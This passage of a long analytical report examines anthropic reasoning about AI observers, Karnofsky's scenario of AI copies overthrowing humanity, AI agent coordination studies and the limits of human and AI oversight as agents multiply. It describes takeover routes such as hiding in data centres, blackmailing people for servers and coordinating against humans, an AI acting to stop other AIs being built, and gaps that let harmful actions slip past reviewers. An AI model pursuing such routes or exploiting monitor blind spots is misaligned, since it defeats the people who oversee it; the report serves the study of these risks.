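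An outsider can also reach either answer. *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) describes two laboratories, one holding a sleeper and the other holding a copy of her only if a coin lands tails. A visitor who opens one door is twice as likely to find somebody after tails, so finding somebody lowers his probability of heads to one third. In the toy world, where nearly all of the 1,000 rooms are empty after heads, a visitor who opens one door has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the human whichever way the coin lands, so finding her leaves his probability of heads at one half. But if a guide always took him to a random occupied room, finding her should raise it to 1,000/1,001. His answer depends on whether he could have found nobody, just as the dispute about SIA depends on whether a person could have failed to exist.

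Readers of the forum post *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* had the same disagreement about much larger numbers. One called the SSA answer wildly overconfident because half the humans who used it would be wrong. Another replied that if humans can't be separated from AIs, only 1 observer in 10^39 would be wrong.

The first reader's approach is closer to how people judge other forecasters. People check a weather service by looking at the days on which it forecast a 99.9 per cent chance of rain. They don't improve its score by also counting people who could already see the rain. The AIs in the toy world are like those people, because they know the result without using any rule.

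However, repeating the experiment changes the problem. If the machine has run two million times and the human knows this, all 1.001 billion observers belong to her reference class, and SSA also gives a probability of one half. Both rules therefore predict the frequency that the experimenter finds when she interviews every human. Armstrong (2011) notes in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that SSA's answers to small problems move towards SIA's as the reference class grows. SSA gives 1,000/1,001 only for a single toss with no other observers anywhere, and nobody can repeat that toss without creating other observers.

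*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) defends SSA against the objection that nobody picked us at random. It argues that the rule doesn't require a real draw. It is enough that a person doesn't know, before taking her memories into account, which of the memory states in the universe will be hers. This defence is reasonable, but it gives experimenters nothing to test, because they can only carry out real draws, and both sides already agree about those.

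### Bets on Sleeping Beauty

Betting might seem a better test than frequencies, since someone who follows a bad rule should lose money. Philosophers usually examine this idea with the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made well known in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she has to say how probable it is that the coin landed heads.

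"Halfers" answer one half, because she always knew she would wake up and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer one third, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. If the experiment is repeated many times, about a third of the awakenings follow heads, but the coin lands heads in about half of the experiments.

A bookmaker can try to exploit Beauty if she is a halfer. On Sunday he offers her a bet that wins £30 on tails and loses £30 on heads. Each time she wakes, he offers her another that wins £20 on heads and loses £20 on tails. Both look fair to her. But after heads she loses £30 and wins £20, and after tails she wins £30 and loses £20 twice, so she is £10 poorer either way. Armstrong notes that Briggs and Hitchcock have used betting arguments of this kind to support SIA.

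Beauty can escape without changing her probabilities if she realises that she will make the same choice at every awakening. Accepting the later bet then means losing £40 on tails or winning £20 on heads, so she refuses it. Evidential decision theory lets her reason like this because it treats her choice as evidence about her other choices, whereas causal decision theory considers only what her present choice causes.

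Thirders who follow evidential decision theory have the opposite problem, because they count the extra awakening twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. They would accept a bet at each awakening that loses £40 on heads and wins £10 on tails. If they also take a Sunday bet that wins £30 on heads and loses £30 on tails, they lose £10 whatever happens. A guaranteed loss therefore shows that a rule for probabilities doesn't fit a rule for decisions, but not which of the two is wrong. Armstrong points out that a causal decision theorist who uses SIA generally makes the same choices as an evidential one who uses SSA.

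### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong leaves the probabilities aside and asks what Beauty should pay for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails, given that the researchers offer her one every time she wakes. The answer depends on what she cares about.

| What Beauty wants | Expected gain at a price of *x* pounds | Most she should pay |
|---|---|---|
| The highest total for all her copies | 1 − 3*x*/2 | 67p |
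| The highest average for her copies | 1/2 − *x* | 50p |

The total counts the gain on tails twice because she buys two coupons. On Sunday, before she falls asleep, she can work out the best price using only the fair coin's probability of one half, and commit to it.

How much a selfish person should pay for a bet depends on whom she counts as herself. Suppose heads creates either Beauty or an identical woman called Snow White, tails creates both, and a bet pays £1 on tails. If Beauty cares only about the particular body she has, she doesn't care what happens in a world with Snow White alone, and she should pay up to 67p. If she would count an identical woman who exists alone as herself, she should pay up to 50p.

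Anthropic decision theory extends this method to agents that aren't exact copies. Armstrong calls a belief about how agents' decisions are connected "self-confirming" if it comes true whenever all of them hold it. For example, identical copies who believe they will choose alike do so, but they would also choose alike if they believed otherwise, so only the first belief is self-confirming. An agent that follows the theory acts on a self-confirming belief when dealing with any other agent willing to do the same, and uses the ordinary probabilities for everything else.

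Applied to the toy world, the method shows where the figure of 1,000/1,001 could come from. Suppose the human can buy a coupon that pays £1 on heads. If she wants the highest total, she should pay up to 50p, because there is one human buyer either way. If she wants the highest average for everyone who exists, a loss after tails hardly matters, because she shares it with 999 AIs. Her expected gain is

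1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x*/1,000

which is zero when *x* is 1,000/1,001. She bets exactly as SSA recommends, although she thinks heads and tails are equally likely.

Armstrong explains the Doomsday Argument in the same way. People who care about average welfare prefer money that arrives in a future with a small population, where it raises the average more, so their values alone make them bet as if they feared extinction. This approach also makes the presumptuous philosopher, who is sure that the universe is the larger of two candidates, seem less strange. He should bet at even odds if he is selfish, but if he cares about everyone's total winnings he should accept enormous odds, because in the larger universe a vast number of philosophers like him win the same bet.

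This advice is useful to anyone who has to act, but it leaves open which future to expect. One could instead score the beliefs themselves, with no money at stake. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, measure Beauty's error by the square of the gap between her probability and the truth. The result again depends on whether one adds up the errors of all her awakenings or averages them. Adding them favours one third, with an expected error of 0.333 against 0.375 for one half. Averaging them favours one half, with 0.25 against 0.278 for one third.

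Kierland and Monton consider both goals acceptable for Beauty, but they prefer a credence of one half in heads when tails creates a duplicate of her on another planet, because she needn't worry about other people's errors. They also point out an odd result of adding up errors. If there is a tiny chance that the world splits into a billion copies every second, a person who adds up the errors of all her copies should become more confident every second that it does, until she is almost certain.

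The dispute between halfers and thirders over the Sleeping Beauty problem is unresolved. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, offers an argument from lucid dreams intended to refute the halfer view. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) reports that Groisman thinks both answers are correct, but for different setups. The forum post *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty* says that halfers and thirders will accept the same bets once the payoffs are specified. If so, betting records can't distinguish halfers from thirders.

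### Olum's conflict with observation

We can also test the rule that we are probably typical against what we already know about our place in the universe. Olum argues in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* that the rule fails this test badly.

The leading theory of the early universe, inflation, implies that space is infinite. Some civilisations must then be billions of years older than ours, and some of those have probably filled their galaxies. If a galaxy has a billion habitable planets with ten billion inhabitants each, its civilisation has 10^19 members, a billion times as many as ours. Even if such civilisations are only a tenth as common as small ones, only about one observer in a hundred million lives in a small civilisation, as we do. Olum thinks the true fraction is less than one in a billion, because some civilisations will have spread to many galaxies, and says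 that scientists should reject any theory whose predictions fail so badly.

Unlike the argument about AI, this one doesn't depend on the future, since the large civilisations exist now. But it tests several assumptions together, and the failure doesn't show which of them is wrong. Olum considers ten ways out, including these:

- *Count civilisations instead of individuals.* Ours would then be typical. Olum compares this to a letter inviting someone to join an experiment with equal numbers of 10-person and 1,000-person groups. She should be 99 per cent confident that she will end up in a large group, even though half of the groups are small.
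- *Only small civilisations wonder about this.* Members of large ones may have settled the question long ago. Olum replies that one could then exclude everyone who has already measured anything we are unsure about, and no observation would count against any theory.
- *Advanced minds are too different from ours to belong to the reference class.* Olum answers that some civilisations would surely spread without changing so much, and one in a billion would be enough to cause the conflict.
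- *Several obstacles combine.* If a civilisation had to pass nine independent hurdles, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, only one in a billion would fill its galaxy. Olum considers this perhaps the best explanation, but still a stretch.

The third reply matters for AI. If digital minds run most large civilisations and have no experiences, those civilisations contain few or no observers. But this removes the conflict only if almost every large civilisation is like that.

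*Too Early?*, Ćirković's reply to Olum, argues that Olum ignores cosmic history, according to *Annotated bibliography* (2023), a guide to the philosophy of astrophysics. The universe becomes more hospitable to life over time, so large civilisations may not have had time to develop. This reply helps if we compare ourselves only with observers alive now. But Olum notes that if we compare ourselves with everyone who will ever live, the later civilisations make our position even more unusual.

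Neal concludes in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that the mistake is treating ourselves as random observers. His method of conditioning on all one's memories produces no paradox, because members of a galactic civilisation don't share our memories.

Olum's result is a problem for SSA but doesn't refute it. Someone who already accepts the Doomsday Argument can treat the same calculation as a successful prediction that almost no civilisation grows large. Anyone who calls the prediction a failure needs independent reasons to think that many civilisations do grow large, and we have never observed any but our own.

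### Running the experiment on AI agents

AI agents would make it possible to run the thought experiments. An operator could toss a coin, start either one instance or a thousand from the same saved state, and ask each for the probability of heads. The operator could erase an instance's memory simply by restarting it from the saved state. No known published study has run such an experiment on real AI instances.

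Testing how copied AI agents reason from their own existence would probably reveal more about the agents than about probability, because the operator can calculate in advance how each answer will score under each way of counting. A language model may also repeat what philosophers have written about Sleeping Beauty. But researchers could learn whether agents treat their copies' decisions as linked to their own, and whether they bet differently when told that all the copies share one budget.

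Such behaviour could matter commercially. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be a single test instance or one of a thousand live ones. It can take a step that costs £100 in the test but saves £1 in each live run. The step has an expected loss of £49.50 per instance, but an operator who pays for every run is equally likely to save £1,000 or lose £100, and so should want the agent to take it. Neither the agent nor the operator has to decide between SSA and SIA.

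Real agents usually have different instructions and conversations, so they won't always choose alike. Armstrong considers two buyers who each have a 50 per cent chance of valuing the tails coupon at 5p more than its face value. They can still be sure of choosing alike when the price is below 67p or above 72p, but not in between. Armstrong leaves aside cases where agents will probably, but not certainly, make the same choice. These are likely to be the most common cases for AI.

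AI systems could also apply the Doomsday Argument to themselves, as people on internet forums have pointed out. If the number of AIs keeps growing exponentially, an AI that exists today is surprisingly early. If it counts only AIs as observers, then under SSA it should be 95 per cent confident that the total number of AIs that will ever exist is less than 20 times the number so far. Capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If the running total of AIs grew at that rate, it would reach this limit in about two years, so the AI should expect the growth to end before then.

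A human can avoid a similar conclusion by leaving AIs out of the reference class, but an AI would find it harder to leave out its own successors. The forum argument's author worries that an AI might act on the belief, for example by trying to stop other AIs from being created. The author estimates the risk of a resulting catastrophe at about 0.1 per cent by multiplying eight guesses.

Human history can't test the rule, and forecasts that come due in two years can't refute it for someone who counts every AI equally, however many of them fail. If growth continued for ten years and then stopped, AIs from roughly the first eight years would have been wrong to expect it to stop within two years, while those from the last two would have been right. Because growth is exponential, the last two years would contain 95 per cent of all AIs. The rule would be right for that same share whenever growth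 stopped.

### Evidence that would change the premises

Evidence about AI consciousness would matter most. In the toy world, suppose the human accepts SSA and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the 999 AIs have experiences. Her probability of heads is then about 67 per cent. It would rise to 99.9 per cent if she were certain that they do, and fall to 50 per cent if she were certain that they don't.

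Evidence about what counts as one observer could matter nearly as much. If the 999 AIs were instances of one model and turned out to share a single experience, there would be only two observers after tails, and the probability of heads would again be 67 per cent.

Discovering many observers elsewhere would weaken the argument, because AI minds on Earth would be a smaller share of all observers. Olum's conflict would disappear if we found that old civilisations nearly always stay small, but it would be harder to resolve if we found a few that fill their galaxies.

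A larger number of running agents would not by itself be enough to test this kind of reasoning. An AI's preference for SSA or SIA would be no better evidence than a philosopher's. Tossing the coin another million times would not help either, because everyone already agrees how many humans would see heads.

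## Whether greater numbers give AI agents greater power

The claim that humans couldn't control a vast population of AI agents doesn't depend on whether the agents are observers. An army of a million robots would be just as hard to defeat if none of them felt anything.

In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that even AIs with ordinary human abilities could kill, enslave or confine everyone if there were enough of them and they worked together. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Other writers had imagined an AI so intelligent that it could invent new weapons or manipulate anyone.

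The argument has four premises:

1. Whoever builds the first human-level AI can soon run hundreds of millions of copies, and the money those copies earn can pay for billions.
2. Each copy can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, perhaps as well as highly paid scientists, engineers and traders.
3. The copies want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it.
4. They can obtain money, servers and eventually weapons that humans can't take away from them.

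Karnofsky assumes the third premise for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons for it to later essays. He concludes that a coordinated attack could succeed but does not claim that one will happen.

### Enough copies, but not yet enough skill

Several hundred million copies would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. By Li's estimate for frontier models, Karnofsky's number is somewhat high as a world total but much too high for one company. This matters because Karnofsky's copies all come from one developer, which makes it easier to believe they would share the same goals.

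The premise about ability doesn't yet hold, as Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's tasks showed.

Large numbers make up for weak skills in some tasks but not in others. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way into a well-defended computer system. A million independent attempts would succeed about a hundred times, and an attacker needs only one success. But if designing a weapon takes an insight that the model can't produce, running a million copies won't help. The break-in estimate also assumes that the attempts are independent, and copies of one model may all try the same thing.

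### What a million opinions are worth

Copies tend to make the same choices and errors because they share weights, training and often instructions. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 for independent agents and 1 for agents that always err together. If *n* agents have an average correlation of *r*, then

effective number of independent judgements = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

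The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, who worked on surveys, where neighbours often give similar answers. Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance of the error by *n*. If the estimates have a correlation of *r* with each other, the variance of the average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as if they were independent. The effective number is how many independent estimates would give the same variance.

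For a million agents with *r* = 0.1, the denominator is about 100,001, so the agents are equivalent to about ten independent judges. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1/*r*.

| Agents | *r* = 0.001 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 91 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 10 | 2.5 |

Current models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such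 pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Ten people doing the same task would be equivalent to nearly six independent judges.

Using models from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same company. Sentence pairs are a narrow test, however, and models might differ more when they make long plans.

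Letting agents talk to each other can make them less independent. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of up to 30 agents in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 agents produced the equivalent of about six different answers when they couldn't see each other's answers, and 1.8 after debating. Combining three different models was the only change that raised the limit on how many different answers a team produced.

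Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that the correlation between answers can fall as a team grows. In teams that did arithmetic without debating, it was roughly 0.4 ÷ *n*^0.25. If that pattern continued, a million agents would produce the equivalent of about 80 independent answers. But this extrapolates a result for 30 agents to a group more than 30,000 times as large, and the teams' correct and incorrect answers stayed correlated at every size.

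These limits apply to judgement, not to all work. A million copies can search a million different files, whatever the value of *r*. Research and other problems that need new ideas are harder to divide.

### How sameness can help agents act together

Correlated agents are bad at correcting each other, but they may find it easier to coordinate. Two copies of an agent can often choose the same meeting place, password or time without exchanging a message. When agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) could choose any letter of the alphabet, most chose A, even before they had any experience of the game.

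Similarity among agents also changes how failures are distributed. Suppose each of a million agents has a 1 per cent chance of obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. The expected number that obey is 10,000 however similar the agents are. If they are independent, the actual number will nearly always be within a few hundred of that. With *r* = 0.1, the standard deviation rises from about 100 to about 31,000. If the agents are identical in every relevant way, there is a 99 per cent chance that none obeys and a 1 per cent chance that all do.

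A company could absorb 10,000 scattered failures a day more easily than a million failures in one minute. Simultaneous failures don't require the agents to have a plan or even any information about each other, so they are more likely than Karnofsky's uprising. They are also less dangerous, because agents that all fail in the same way may do nothing useful afterwards.

A large group can also fail to control a system because it reacts too strongly. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026) models a population that repeatedly votes on whether to raise or lower a setting, seeing the result of each vote before the next. Larger majorities detect smaller errors, but their reaction to a small error grows with the square root of the number of voters. In one example, a group of 51 settles, while a group of 249 keeps swinging between two opposite settings. Waiting longer between votes makes the group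 more stable. The model is purely theoretical, and its voters are independent, but it shows that a population can have a lot of influence over a system without being able to control it.

### Groups that agree without a leader

Karnofsky's third premise requires AIs both to coordinate and to want to overthrow humanity. Researchers have mostly studied the coordination, using small groups and harmless choices.

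In a 2025 study in *Science Advances*, Flint Ashery and colleagues usually worked with groups of 24 copies of one model. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five turns, and nobody told them that they belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 reached agreement about as quickly.

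A group could develop a preference that its members didn't start with. Llama 3.1 agents chose Q and M about equally often on their first turn. By the third turn they favoured M, because they responded differently to successes and failures depending on the letter. Testing a single agent with no memory would not have revealed the preference.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the letter the group had rejected. To change everyone else's choice, these agents had to make up from 2 to 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and the letters. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

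A group can also get stuck in an opinion that it would not normally choose. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, mostly in groups of 50. They repeatedly picked an agent at random, told it what all the others thought and asked for its own opinion. The chance that it chose the first opinion was close to

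½ × (1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)])

The group's current opinion, *m*, ranges from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own preference. If β is large and *h* is small, a majority can persist even when it goes against that preference.

In one run, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion about gender to a group of 50. The group adopted that opinion and kept it after the 35 left. But 225 agents opposed to renewable energy had no lasting effect on another group of 50, because its members' own preference was too strong.

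De Marzo and colleagues call these unusual group opinions "misaligned", but none of them involves turning against humans. The experiment supports the weaker claim that safety tests on single agents don't guarantee how a group will behave. Tipping points could also help defenders, who could add their own agents to push a group back.

Coordination also happens outside such games. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) describes thousands of agents that organised themselves on a wiki, although nobody had asked them to cooperate and none could remember its previous runs. They did this almost entirely by copying what earlier agents had written. A simulation in which agents picked at random from the last hundred lines of the wiki's feed reproduced the number of agents that gathered on each page.

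Coordination among AI agents can depend on small details in their instructions. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents shared a storage space without knowing it. One model's agents coordinated in all 50 trials when their instructions included a sentence telling them to check their workspace again before submitting their work, but in only one of 50 trials without that sentence.

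Researchers also disagree about how to interpret what large groups of agents do. According to *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), some studies of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, report economies, religion-like movements and the beginnings of government among its hundreds of thousands of agents, while others conclude that little is really happening there.

In a more serious case in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Such cases show that agents can coordinate on harmful actions without anyone asking them to, but not that the agents shared a lasting goal of taking power.

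### From fifty agents to a million

Running a million language-model agents in an experiment would be very expensive. To study large groups more cheaply, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory of past turns, then ran the game with those stored probabilities instead of the model. In small groups, the results closely matched those of real agents.

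Larger groups were more predictable. Groups of GPT-4o agents that had to choose between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63 per cent of runs at the smallest size shown and in all runs at the largest. Above a certain size, a group that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", a reversal that a test with five agents would have missed.

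*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) also found that agreement changed little with population size. In populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 small neural networks that learned to name objects, agreement on names stayed between 91 and 92 per cent. However, these networks are much simpler than language models and learn by changing their weights.

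These results would probably still hold if a million agents played exactly the same game, because random differences between agents matter less in larger groups, and beyond 10,000 agents those differences had almost stopped affecting the outcome. The bigger problem is that a real population of that size wouldn't be playing the same game.

De Marzo and colleagues told each agent what all the others thought, which would be impractical with a million agents. Each agent would instead see a sample or a summary, and the form of the summary affects how agents respond. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) reports that GPT agents aligned with each other when they read a summary of the group's state but not when they saw histograms. Claude agents did the opposite when the influence between agents was stronger. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms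 in agent societies* (2026) adds that a model may respond differently to a count, a percentage and a story about one named person, even if all three convey the same fact.

Real agents also run on different models, have different instructions and mostly deal with a few regular partners, whereas the agents in these games were copies of one another and met at random. The general finding that agents pick up each other's habits is still likely to hold for millions of agents, but the exact thresholds are unlikely to. The 2 per cent figure therefore does not show that 20,000 agents could redirect a million.

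Agreeing on a letter is also much easier than agreeing to revolt. Every agent in the letter game gained points by matching its partner. An agent that joined a revolt would have to act against its instructions, hide what it was doing and trust others to do the same.

### Agents with no property and rival employers

Even a million agents that agreed on a goal would need resources to pursue it. They run on other people's computers, and the money they earn belongs to whoever operates them. Karnofsky accepts that humans could attack or switch off the few places where most of the servers are. In his scenario, the AIs therefore behave well until they have a safe base, much as most would-be revolutionaries wait until they see a real chance of winning. The AIs might persuade or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or make a company's data centre appear to be working normally. Karnofsky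 thinks a fairly modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs.

Current hardware makes it look difficult for a large number of AI agents to run in secret. A million agents on the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about 16 megawatts at the efficiency Nvidia reported for its GB300 system. A million agents on frontier models would need roughly 180 to 940 megawatts, and today's largest AI data centres use about one gigawatt. Agents could hardly build a data centre in secret, though they might hide inside one that already runs them.

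A few thousand copies would be much easier to hide. Karnofsky also considers this case, in which a single AI breaks into enough servers to copy itself, recruits some people and earns money to expand. But at that stage the AIs don't outnumber anyone, so their success depends on their skill and on how well people protect their computers. They would gain greater numbers after the most difficult part of the plan.

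Numbers also matter less when agents work for rivals, because the total is then a poor guide to how much force any one side can use. If 100 million agents are divided equally among a thousand companies, each company has 100,000, and if one company's agents try to steal from another, they face an equal number of defenders.

Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or governments won't protect people if the AIs on all sides prefer to cooperate with each other. The relevant comparison is then between the number and resources of all AIs and those of all humans. Whether rivalry protects people therefore depends on whether agents are more loyal to their employers or to other AIs.

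The evidence on how similarly AI agents behave doesn't settle whether greater numbers give them greater power. Rival companies often use the same model, and even different models make many of the same errors, so one malicious message could disable both an attacker's agents and a defender's. But agents that make the same errors can still have opposing goals, just as two copies of a chess program will choose the same openings and still play to beat each other.

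Researchers could test agents' loyalty by putting copies of one model on opposite sides of a negotiation and giving them a private channel. If the copies regularly betrayed their employers to help each other, Karnofsky's reply would become much stronger. If they kept bargaining hard even when they knew they were copies, rivalry would offer more protection, at least for that model.

The ability to switch agents off gives people power only if they notice a problem in time and can tolerate the consequences of a shutdown. Switching off a chatbot causes little disruption. If agents run payments, hospitals and power grids, switching them all off could do more immediate harm than leaving them on, even if every server has a working switch.

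### Losing influence without a takeover

People could become this dependent on AI without any agent breaking a rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep those citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, the government has much less reason to do so.

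In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP, and workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues expect both shares to fall if AI replaces human labour and nobody redistributes the income. Companies have strong reasons to replace human workers, because AI workers are easy to copy and a company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't.

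When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others as a result. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, which may bring weaker rules and faster automation. As people spend more time with AI companions and AI-made media, they may become less willing to resist.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may keep getting richer while their share of economic power shrinks. For example, if the economy grew tenfold while total wages only doubled, workers' share would fall from 60 to 12 per cent. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic necessities, even though the overall economy is thriving.

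Gradual disempowerment requires many capable agents, but they don't need to share a goal or steal anything. It can happen even if the agents serve rival employers, because competition between those employers drives it. Each company could keep full control of its own agents while people in general lost influence over the economy.

The weakest step in the argument is from losing jobs to losing power. People who don't work can still own shares, vote and command police forces. Kulveit and colleagues reply that voters would have less leverage over a state that no longer needed their work. Countries that depend on oil revenue provide some evidence for this, since several are autocracies whose governments rely little on taxing wages. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a large source of income that needs few workers.

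The process also takes time, which gives people chances to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while AI still couldn't do some essential jobs, people who could do them would keep their bargaining power, and their wages might even rise.

The ratio of agents to humans is a poor measure of how much influence people have lost. A billion agents that helped people do their jobs could leave workers as powerful as before, while ten million that replaced every civil servant, soldier and engineer in one country could leave its citizens with very little leverage. Labour's share of income is a better indicator, although it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

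## How human oversight holds up as agents multiply

People control AI agents to the extent that they can notice what the agents do, correct it when it goes wrong, and stop it. Suppose an airline lets agents rebook passengers, and the agents start giving away free tickets. The airline notices the problem when someone spots the tickets, and corrects it when staff cancel them and fix the agents' instructions. It has stopped the problem only when every agent has quit issuing free tickets.

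More agents could make it harder for people to notice problems, correct them, and stop the agents. Noticing a problem requires human attention, correcting it requires someone who understands what happened, and stopping the agents requires a command that reaches every copy.

### Ten billion actions and a million reviewers

Suppose 100 million agents are at work, a number within Li's range for frontier models on the hardware shipped through 2027. If each takes 100 consequential actions a day, such as sending a payment or changing a program, they take 10 billion actions in total. A reviewer who spends one minute on each action can check 480 in an eight-hour day, so a million reviewers can check 480 million:

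480 million ÷ 10 billion = 4.8 per cent

Checking everything would take about 21 million reviewers. If the number of agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, as the hardware's capacity for agents recently did, the same million people could review about 1 per cent of actions. Many decisions also need more than a minute of review. At ten minutes each, the share reviewed before that growth would fall from 4.8 per cent to 0.48 per cent.

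The share of agents' actions that people check can be very different from the share of harm they prevent, because the latter depends on how they choose what to check.

### Sampling and sorting by risk

Checking actions at random is a good way to measure how often agents break rules. If 1 per cent of actions are violations, a random sample of 10,000 will usually estimate the rate to within 0.2 percentage points. The precision is practically the same whether the agents took a million actions or ten billion, so growth in the number of agents hardly affects this kind of oversight.

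Random checks also catch faults that recur. At 4.8 per cent coverage, reviewers have a 4.8 per cent chance of seeing any single violation, but a 91 per cent chance of seeing at least one of 50. Because copies share faults, a fault found in one copy may be present in millions. The operator can then correct all the copies with one change to their instructions, which no manager can do with a million employees.

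Reviewing a random sample of agents' actions is a poor defence against rare actions that nobody can undo. If reviewers check 5 per cent of actions and one agent wires a company's savings to a criminal, there is a 95 per cent chance that no reviewer sees the transfer. A reviewer who does see it may be too late to stop it.

Companies can instead reserve human review for high-risk actions. Suppose one action in a million is seriously harmful, or 10,000 a day, and a filter sends the riskiest 1 per cent of all actions to the million reviewers. Each reviewer then checks 100 actions a day, with almost five minutes for each. If the filter picks out 90 per cent of the harmful actions, reviewers see 9,000 of them instead of the 480 they would see by sampling.

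The other 1,000 go ahead without review because they looked safe. Reviewing is also tedious, since each reviewer encounters a harmful action only about once in 111 working days. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight, and that long use of AI erodes the critical judgement an overseer needs. The paper draws on earlier research into automation and does not measure this effect in people who supervise agents.

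Human review is expensive too. It made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent, while tokens made up 20 to 25 per cent. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites these McKinsey figures in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. If tokens became 13 times cheaper and nothing else changed, review would account for over 90 per cent of the cost, and the bank would have a strong reason to cut it.

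Pan suggests that companies decide which actions need human approval based on their effect on customers, the money at stake, how uncertain the decision is and whether anyone can reverse it, then check whether approval catches real problems or only adds delay.

### Reviewers that share the agents' errors

Companies can avoid the shortage of human reviewers by having AI systems review agents' actions. If checking an action takes a tenth as much computing power as performing it, a company can review every action with 10 per cent more hardware, however many agents it runs. Coverage rises from 4.8 to 100 per cent, and oversight then depends on how much the AI reviewers miss.

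Suppose each AI reviewer misses 10 per cent of harmful actions. Three reviewers with independent errors would all miss the same action 0.1 per cent of the time, leaving 10 of the day's 10,000 harmful actions undetected. If half of each reviewer's misses instead came from a blind spot that all three share, they would all miss about 5 per cent, or 500 harmful actions a day. Adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would barely reduce that number. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about two independent judges, which suggests that current models share many blind spots.

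The problem is worse when the reviewer is a copy of the agent it reviews, because it is likely to overlook the same rules.

People can estimate how much AI reviewers miss by checking a sample of the actions the reviewers approve. If people check 10,000 approved actions and find five violations, 10 billion approved actions probably include between 2 and 12 million. This takes little labour, but it works only if people can recognise violations.

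### What happened to review at one software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm where AI greatly increased the amount of work to review. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reads before they take effect. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

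| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By the end, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved the rest without commenting.

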